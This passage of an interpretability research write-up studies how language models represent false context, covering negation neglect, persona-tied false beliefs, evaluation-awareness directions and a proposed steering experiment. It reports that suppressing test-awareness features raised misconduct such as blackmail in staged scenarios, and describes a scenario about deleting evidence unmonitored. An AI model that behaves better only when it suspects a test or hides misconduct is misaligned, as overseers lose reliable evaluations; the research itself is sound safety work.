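| Open Character Training | +0.12 | +0.09 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful medical advice | +0.28 | +0.15 | 56% | 82% |

Prompting the models to play a character, or showing them examples of the character's answers, also changed what they said but had little effect on the probe's output. When prompted, Llama took on the character's identity in every test answer, so the effect wasn't small because the model failed to play the role. Ordinary role-play seems to leave a model's representation of the facts mostly intact.

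The contrast with harmful advice is real, but the figures in the table cover different kinds of claim. The scores for role-play concern beliefs from the character's era, while the increases of 0.28 and 0.15 concern claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. Scores for these claims changed more than for any others, and scores for neutral claims hardly changed. The rates of 56% and 82% cover all 13 kinds of claim in the test, including the neutral ones. For some kinds of claim, the probe scores changed little even though the model strongly defended the claims.

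The probe also seems to respond partly to plausibility. In Llama, role-play training raised the score of the era's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, so they had scored about 0.38 before training, well above the average false statement. Beliefs that educated people once held tend to sound sensible, so a truth probe may score them higher than other false statements whether or not the model is playing a character.

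Neither kind of training produced the pattern that a single falsity variable predicts. Role-play training made the model say false things with little change to its truth scores, so a separate variable could control the answers. The direction for a character's beliefs is not that variable, because it separates falsehoods the character would accept from those the character would reject. Training on harmful advice changed the truth scores, but only for some subjects, and by changing the model's weights rather than its context.

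### Documents that deny their own claims

Training can also make a model accept a claim that every training document labels as false. Researchers named this effect *negation neglect* in 2026. They wrote documents about six invented claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They added several sentences before and after each document to warn that the story was fabricated. They then either put the documents in a model's prompt or finetuned the model on them.

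| What Qwen3.5 397B received | Answers that treated the claims as true |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Finetuning on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Finetuning on documents without warnings | 92.4% |

The warnings were evidently clear enough to the model, because it mostly rejected the claims when the documents were in its prompt. After finetuning on the documents, the warnings made almost no difference to whether it accepted the claims. Repeating them around every sentence that mentioned the claim did not reduce acceptance much. In a smaller version of the model, labels describing the claims as fictional or unlikely were similarly ineffective.

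*We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* describes negation neglect as a failure to learn a condition. The researchers want the model to learn that the story follows a warning, but the model behaves as if they had trained it without the warning.

The difference arises because attention can combine a warning in the prompt with the claim each time the model answers, whereas training adjusts the weights to make the next token in each document more probable. In training, the warning is just more text to predict from, not an instruction to ignore the story, and it will be missing from the prompt when somebody later asks who won the race.

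A simple calculation shows how the claim can escape from its warning. Let the model's score for the claim be

score = a + b·L

where L is 1 if the text contains a warning and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of the claim is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Before training, let a = −4 and b = 0, which gives 2%. Every training document has a warning, so L is always 1 and each step of training raises a and b by the same amount. When the score reaches 2, the claim has a probability of 88%, and a and b have each risen by 3. Without the warning, the score is now −1 and the probability is 27%.

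In a real model, the warning is one cue among many. Suppose ten other cues, such as the singer's name and the event, appear in both the documents and the later question. If all eleven contribute equally to the increase of 6, the score without the warning is −4 + 6 × 10/11 = 1.45, and the probability is 81%. Text that denies the claim without a separate warning would lower the shared cues' contributions again.

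The wording of the documents also matters. When the researchers wrote the denial into the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", the model accepted one claim 0% of the time and another 7%, because such documents never train it to produce the false sentence. Acceptance was intermediate, at 40%, when the documents kept the false story but added the correct version of events.

In a further experiment, the model learned the condition but did not keep it. The researchers mixed the documents with 150 questions whose answers denied the claim. The resulting model rejected the claim and predicted new documents just as well as a model trained without the questions. When the researchers removed the questions and continued training, the model soon began to accept the claim again. The calculation above doesn't explain this change, because a and b should change little once the model predicts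 the documents well. The researchers conclude that training favours solutions in which the claim is true, but they don't know why.

A model may be less likely to store a claim if the prompt already supplies it. In a brief check, the researchers described the claim in the user's message and did not train the model to predict that description. The model learned to write the documents without accepting the claim. Sutradhar and Roger's results also suggest this. At the lowest learning rate they used (the setting that controls the size of each change to the weights), their model accepted claims in the tag but not the same claims without it. At higher rates, it began to accept them without the tag too.

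Negation neglect is weak evidence against a falsity variable that strongly guides learning. If the warnings had switched on such a variable, the model could have learned to connect each story to it, and would then have rejected the stories when the variable was off. Instead, the model learned the stories separately from their warnings. But this finetuning repeated a few claims thousands of times, unlike ordinary training on varied text. The result also reflects what the weights retain, which may differ from what the model represents as it reads a warning.

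A label that marks material as false can partly survive finetuning if it ties the falsehood to a particular speaker. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training the model on about 20,000 documents that said Qwen3 held a certain belief and that the belief was false. When these documents were only in the prompt, the model said that Qwen3 held the belief but didn't answer as though it were true. After finetuning, it answered as though the belief were true moderately often, mainly when the prompt told it that it was Qwen3. It did so less often when the prompt named Claude instead, or when the belief could harm the user.

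This looks like a false belief that the model uses for one speaker and not for others, as the persona account predicts. But the experiment measured only answers, and the model may have treated "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to behave as the documents described.

### Staged scenes

Some features respond both to false statements and to invented situations. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes one, found by training a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and labelled "fake or suspicious content". It activates strongly around false statements and made-up terms, and it makes words such as "fake" and "fraud" more probable. It also activates on staged scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, such as a set of emails that gives it material for blackmail. On two of four sets of scenarios, its activity grew more during the later stages of training than any other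 feature's. The researchers suppressed this feature and 13 other directions linked to fiction, simulation or testing, one at a time, and each time the model remarked less often that it was in a test. On one set of 100 scenarios, suppressing some of the directions raised the rate of misconduct from zero to as much as 8 or 9%, while suppressing ten random features caused none.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a related signal in open models. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts stating that the model was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. In the best layer of each of six models, this direction separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7. A prompt's score hardly predicted whether the model would mention being in a test. The direction may also partly track style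 and subject, which differ between benchmark questions and real conversations. The replayed conversations in the work of Lampinen and colleagues give only weak evidence about forged transcripts, because factuality scores would not reveal whether Gemma also represented the replayed words as someone else's.

A model can recognise a staged scene without finding any false statements. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the model learns of a check that could expose its misconduct, and then of a maintenance period when it could delete the evidence without leaving a record. The convenient timing is suspicious even if every checkable fact in the emails is correct. A real customer can also send an email full of errors, and a model that detects them should still treat the customer as real. A feature that activates in both cases may track a general impression that something is not genuine, which is broader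 than a representation that the context is false.

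## How an experiment could find the representation or rule it out

This proposed experiment combines published methods. Researchers would give a model falsehoods on several subjects, look for one direction in its activations that marks them all, and then test whether the model uses it. The model's answers must get worse after false text, even on subjects the text doesn't mention, because otherwise there is no lost accuracy to restore. Ideally, researchers would run the experiment on both a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a version of the same model trained as an assistant.

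### Four factors to vary

Each prompt has an opening line, ten short statements, the words "Next item:" and then one more statement. The researchers vary four things independently:

- whether the ten statements are mostly true or mostly false
- whether the next statement is true or false
- whether the text comes from the user, the assistant or a quoted document
- whether the opening line suggests an error, a lie, fiction or a joke

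| Genre | Example of an opening line |
|---|---|
| Error | Tom filled in this sheet in a hurry and guessed a lot. |
| Lie | Tom wrote this sheet for a rival he hoped would fail the exam. |
| Fiction | On the planet Oru, Tom read this sheet to his class. |
| Joke | Tom wrote this sheet to make his friends laugh. |

Each opening line appears equally often before true and false statements, so genre doesn't predict whether the context is false. The same false statements can be presented as errors or as lies, so a direction that separates the two probably tracks intent. If the direction responds to false statements everywhere except in fiction, it may track whether somebody is asserting a falsehood.

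The four factors give 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 48 kinds of prompt. The researchers would write each kind for ten subjects, such as sums, capitals, chemistry and medicine.

A false context should use the same words as its true counterpart:

```
true:   Paris is in France. Tokyo is in Japan. Lima is in Peru.
false:  Paris is in Japan. Tokyo is in Peru. Lima is in France.
```

Nine of the ten statements follow this pattern. The tenth is the same true statement in both versions, so a signal about only the latest statement can't distinguish the two versions. Extra prompts with two, five or seven false statements would show whether a signal that does distinguish them grows with the share of false statements.

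### Reading before the next claim

The researchers record the activation at the colon after "Next item". Attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, so the activation there is the same whether the next statement is true or false. A probe that predicts the truth of the next statement from this activation should therefore do no better than chance, and a higher score would mean there is a mistake in the set-up.

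Positions before the colon are less suitable. When Marks and Tegmark took activations from the last word of a statement, the activations sometimes varied mainly with the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. The full stop avoids much of this problem, but it carries information about the statement before it. The colon comes a few tokens later, and the wording there is the same in every prompt.

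The researchers take a second reading at the full stop of the next statement to test whether the context has changed what the model represents as true. They use an ordinary truth probe fitted without any context. If false context lowers the scores of true and false statements equally, the context as a whole has shifted the activations. If it raises the scores of false statements and lowers those of true ones, either the model now represents their truth values differently or the probe was tracking what the text would assert.

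### Finding the direction and counting dimensions

At each layer, the researchers subtract the average activation for true contexts from the average for false ones to get a vector v. Each speaker and genre is equally common among the true and false contexts, so their average effects cancel. The researchers should also calculate v separately for each speaker and genre. If the vectors for the user and the assistant point in different directions, the model may represent falsehood separately for each speaker.

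They then calculate v from nine subjects and test it on the tenth, repeating this until every subject has been left out once. This can expose reliance on superficial cues. *A Single Direction of Truth* reports that a detector based on overlapping words had an F1 score of 0.78 on one news dataset, but only 0.42 when trained on that dataset and tested on another. Moving from sums to medicine would be a harder test than moving between two sets of news articles.

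One way to count dimensions is to calculate a vector for each subject, scale all ten to length 1 and find the single direction that captures most of them. If every pair of vectors has the same cosine similarity c, which is not negative, the share of their squared length along that direction is

(1 + 9c) / 10

Suppose each of ten subjects gives a unit vector, and every pair of vectors has cosine similarity c. If c = 0.8, one direction can capture 82% of the vectors' total squared length. If c = 0.1, it can capture 19%, not much more than the 10% for ten perpendicular vectors. Random variation between prompts also lowers c, so the researchers should first split each subject's prompts in half and check how closely the vectors from the two halves agree.

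The captured share doesn't show how many dimensions the model uses, so the researchers would repeat the ablation, removing one direction, then two, then more, until removing another restores no further accuracy.

### Steering, ablation and the recovery calculation

To test whether the direction v causes errors, the researchers add it to the activations after a true context, from the colon onward. They replace the next statement with a question on a subject the context did not mention. The model must answer this question correctly when the context is empty. If v carries the falsity variable, errors should rise even though the context contains no relevant false answer to copy.

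Higher error rates alone would not show that an experiment had found the representation. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) points out that existing work on steering doesn't by itself distinguish a fixed direction for a task from an effect that depends on the input. A vector might just make "no" more likely, which lowers accuracy when the correct answer is "yes" and raises it when the correct answer is "no". The test should therefore include equal numbers of questions with each answer. The researchers should also check that the steered model can still copy a word or recite the alphabet, since a vector that damages the model will cause errors of every kind.

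For the reverse test, the researchers ablate the direction after a false context. Setting the component along v to zero could produce activations the model never normally has, so it is safer to replace the component with its average value after true contexts. In the two-number example from the introduction, this replacement moves the average false activation exactly to the average true one. They should make the replacement at every token from the colon onward and in several layers, because a later layer could otherwise compute from the earlier text that the context is false.

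Suppose that accuracy on unrelated subjects is 95% after a true context and 40% after a false one, and that ablation raises the 40% to 84%. The share of the loss recovered is

(84 − 40) / (95 − 40) = 44 / 55 = 80%

This has the same form as Marks and Tegmark's normalised indirect effect, but uses accuracy instead of the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE. The same calculation works for steering. If adding v after a true context lowers accuracy from 95% to 62%, it reproduces 33 points of the 55-point loss, or 60%.

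The recovered share is reliable only if accuracy first falls a lot. With 500 separate questions in each condition, the margin of error on the 80% is about 7 percentage points. If accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%, as Gemma 3 27B's did on general facts after the conversation about chakras, the margin on the same 80% would be about 35 points.

The shares of the loss recovered by intervening on different components don't have to add up to 100%. If a falsity variable switches on the copying heads, ablating the variable might recover 80% of the loss and removing the heads 70%. Doing both would then recover about 80%. If the two causes were independent, doing both should recover more.

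### Controls

The researchers should repeat the analysis after randomly shuffling the true and false labels among the contexts, before calculating v. An activation has thousands of numbers, so a linear probe can separate a few hundred contexts perfectly on its training data even when the labels are random. A probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 50% on the subject left out of training.

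Adding random vectors of the same length as v tests whether any disturbance of that size would change the answers. In the worked example, a random vector might raise accuracy from 40% to 42%, recovering 4% of the loss. *A Single Direction of Truth* used the unsteered model as its baseline, which shows that steering had an effect but not that the effect was specific to the probe direction. A random vector is a weak comparison because activations vary mainly along relatively few directions. Vectors for other real differences between contexts, such as formal versus informal style, would be a harder test.

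The experiment also needs a set of contexts that separates falsity from surprise. Some should contain obscure truths to which the model assigns low probability, and others common misconceptions to which it assigns high probability. If the truths average 8 bits of surprise per statement and the misconceptions 2, a direction for surprise will score the truths higher, while a direction for falsity should score the misconceptions higher. This test works only if the model can identify the misconceptions as false. Marks and Tegmark used plain and negated statements to separate truth from likelihood, and a suitable mixture of the two would also give true and false contexts the same average surprise.

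A fourth control is a classifier that sees only the input. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, used it to re-examine claims that models can monitor their own internal states. One of these claims came from Ji-An and colleagues, who scored sentences about everyday conduct along a direction in a model's activations and divided the scores into two groups. The model saw some of the sentences with their group labels and had to predict the label of a new one. Its success seemed to show that it had access to its own activations.

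Singh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the average of each sentence's input vectors, before any layer had processed them. The classifier predicted the labels about as well as the model did. When they instead used a direction fitted to randomly shuffled labels, which were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label. The model had probably been learning what the sentences in each group had in common.

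Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in a study closer to the question of false context. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models evidence for a false answer, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly each answer dominated inside the model. The models then had to predict which of three levels this measure fell into. For the true answer, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. A classifier that saw only the input vectors for words such as "France" and "Rome", and none of the evidence, was right 57% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, which learned from 450 examples while the model had 30 in its prompt, but it shows that the words alone carry much of the information needed to predict the level.

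In the proposed experiment, a baseline classifier would see only the average of the context's input vectors. It couldn't tell matched true and false contexts apart, because they contain the same words and so have identical averages. A probe that succeeds deeper in the model must therefore use how the words are combined. The probe must also be simple, because a classifier that was itself a capable language model could use the text and its own knowledge of the facts to tell whether the context is false.

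Singh and colleagues also give a reason not to ask the model whether its context is false. They told models that somebody might interfere with their activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B often detected such interference, but they also reported it when the researchers had only added instructions to the prompt, such as a statement that the model was obsessed with a topic. When the researchers offered prompt changes as another possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two apart. Likewise, a model that reports a problem with its context might be responding only to odd text. The experiment should include true contexts with strange formatting to check whether v responds to oddness.

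### Vectors that summarise a task

Another method treats answering falsely as a task that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, argued that a model often compresses such examples into a single *task vector*, which then controls how it answers a new question. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced similar vectors to a few attention heads. Adding one of these *function vectors* made a model perform the task in prompts without examples and in ordinary text. Adding the sum of two vectors could, to some extent, make it perform a more complex task.

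*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) describes a method that would also work for false sums. Each prompt contains 60 examples of an invented operation, such as one that always returns the first of two numbers, followed by an unfinished example. The method combines activations from 100 such prompts into one vector per layer. To find which layer holds the task, it inserts each vector at the equals sign of a single unfinished example and measures how often the model performs the operation.

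Researchers could extract one vector from questions about capitals with wrong answers and another from the same questions with right answers. Subtracting the second vector from the first should remove most of the information about capitals. The researchers would then insert the difference into a prompt that contains only a chemistry question. If the model had learned a rule such as "name a different country's capital", the difference should have little effect on the chemistry answer. If the difference contains a falsity variable, it should make the answer wrong.

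*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) requires a successful task vector to work better than no examples and nearly as well as the full set of examples. By that standard, if the false examples lower accuracy on chemistry to 40%, inserting the vector should lower it to about 40% too.

Contexts that mix true and false answers would also be informative. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, five false answers out of ten might put the vector about halfway between its values for entirely true and entirely false contexts. If the model instead sorts speakers into reliable and unreliable ones, its representation should change more abruptly as the number of false answers increases.

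The standard way of finding the relevant heads may already pick up some information about falsity. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes how researchers record a head's average output on correct examples, then insert it into prompts where they have shuffled the answers among the questions. A head scores highly if this helps the model answer correctly. When the task is naming capitals, the shuffled prompt is a false context, so a head whose output represents that the earlier answers were right could score highly without representing the task itself.

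Steering with these vectors mostly brings out abilities a model already has. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested 12 tasks on 6 models and found that steering worked best on tasks the models could already do fairly well without examples, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. Steering got a base version of Llama to name a word's category 8.5% of the time, and a base version of Gemma 90.2% of the time. If falsity failed to transfer in one model, that would therefore be weak evidence about others.

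A vector that produced wrong answers on every subject might still represent an instruction to answer wrongly rather than the fact that the context is false. The speaker conditions can help distinguish these two possibilities. GPT-3.5 mostly answered correctly when the same kind of wrong answers had a system label. If a model answers correctly in that condition while the context still scores high on v, the model represents the falsehoods without treating them as an example to follow.

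### Reading words in the workspace

The Jacobian lens, which Sutradhar and Roger used to look for words about falsehood, doesn't depend on how researchers sort the contexts, unlike v and the task vectors. Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the lens. The method averages an activation's effects at the same token and later ones over 1,000 varied prompts, so the lens shows words that the model tends to output immediately or later. The paper calls the set of representations found this way a workspace, after a theory of human consciousness in which many brain processes share a small amount of information. About 25 of these word directions are active at a time, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in activations.

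But they have a large effect on reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" before the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer to 6. Across 50 prompts that required a similar hidden step, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

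The paper also describes a case that resembles a false context. During a safety test, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. On the tokens of those results, the lens showed words including "fake", "false", "fraud" and "injection". The model replied without using the results or mentioning that they looked fabricated. This is a single transcript, and "injection" suggests that the model had detected a familiar kind of attack, which it could do without checking any facts.

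In the proposed experiment, researchers would read the scores for "false", "wrong", "fictional" and "joke" at the colon. High scores for "wrong" after errors and "fictional" after stories would suggest that the model represents each genre separately. The prompts would have to avoid these words, because in the paper's experiments, mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as asking the model to think about it.

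The lens could also help interpret v. In the paper's experiments, researchers split vectors for ordinary concepts into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word part held 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's word part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%. Splitting v in the same way would show whether it contains directions for words about falsehood and which part restores accuracy.

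Information about falsity could still affect a model's predictions without passing through the workspace. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace after a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 reported that the passage was in French and named a French author, but it continued the passage in Spanish. It also detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. A model may similarly use the falsity of a context to continue a text without representing "false" in a form it could report.

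The lens could also start working too late in the network. In the Claude models, it gives meaningful results only from about 38% of the way through the layers. The critical layer in Pythia-6.9B comes earlier, at 28%, so if the lens starts working at a similar depth there, it would miss a variable that activates the first copying heads.

### What each account predicts

The table assumes that the controls for surprise and wording have worked.

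| Measurement | One falsity variable | Copying and mismatch detection | Context changes what is represented as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score along v on a subject left out of training | High after false contexts | Near chance | Near chance |
| Dimensions needed | One or a few | Different ones for different rules | Different ones for different claims |
| Same falsehoods from another speaker | Same score, though answers may differ | Depends on how closely the examples match the question | Depends on whether the model accepts what the speaker says |
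| Truth of the next statement | Any change applies to every subject | Little change | Changes only where earlier claims are relevant |
| Adding v after a true context | More errors on unrelated subjects | Little more effect than a random vector | Few errors on unrelated subjects |
| Ablating v after a false context | Accuracy returns on every subject | Little recovery unless v overlaps with what the heads copy | Little recovery on unrelated subjects |
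| Task vector moved to another subject | Wrong answers | The old rule, or no effect | Little effect |
| Workspace at the colon | Possibly words for falsehood | Perhaps the rule, but no general sign of falsehood | Perhaps the claims the model has accepted |

Mixed results are quite likely. For example, v might work across subjects but only for text from the assistant. That would be evidence that the model tracks how reliable each speaker is, which is close to the persona account. If v predicted falsity on every subject but steering with v and ablating it had no effect, the activations would contain the information, but there would be no evidence that the model uses it.

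### Interpreting a null result

If accuracy on unrelated subjects doesn't fall after false text, recovery can't be calculated, and the experiment can test only whether the model represents the falsity, not whether it uses that representation. Newer models may well stay accurate after false text while still detecting it, as GPT-4 did when it commented on the false sums.

A failure to find v on subjects left out of training would be more informative. If each subject has 240 true and 240 false contexts, an AUC near 0.50 has a margin of error of about 0.05, so it would count against any shared linear signal with an AUC much above 0.55 at that token and layer. The researchers would also have to show that the same method can detect something else, such as whether the context is in Spanish or French. If it can, a weak method is a less likely explanation for the failure.

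Such a result wouldn't rule out a variable that the model represents nonlinearly, or one that forms only after the next question begins. A nonlinear variable wouldn't be simple in the hypothesis's sense, but it could still affect answers. The researchers could look for a late variable by repeating the readings within the question, but they could then no longer separate it cleanly from the next claim.

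Failed steering is weaker evidence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering often fails because the differences within individual pairs of examples point in conflicting directions. Suppose one pair of contexts differs by (1, 3) and another by (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0), which has length 1, while each difference has length of about 3.2, so adding the average would reproduce little of either change. The researchers should report how closely the individual differences agree with v. They should also look at individual answers, because *Steerable but Not Decodable* notes that a higher average score can hide cases where steering pushed the model the wrong way.

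If v is readable but steering with it causes no errors on unrelated subjects, the variable might still make the model copy more strongly. Researchers could test this by following a true context with film reviews that have the arbitrary labels A or B. If adding v makes the model follow the labelling pattern more closely, the direction affects copying.

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis would come from a model whose accuracy fell sharply on unrelated subjects after false text. If v scored at chance on every subject left out of training, and ablating the best few directions restored no more accuracy than ablating random vectors, a simple falsity variable could hardly be causing that model's errors. A larger model or one trained differently might still have such a variable.
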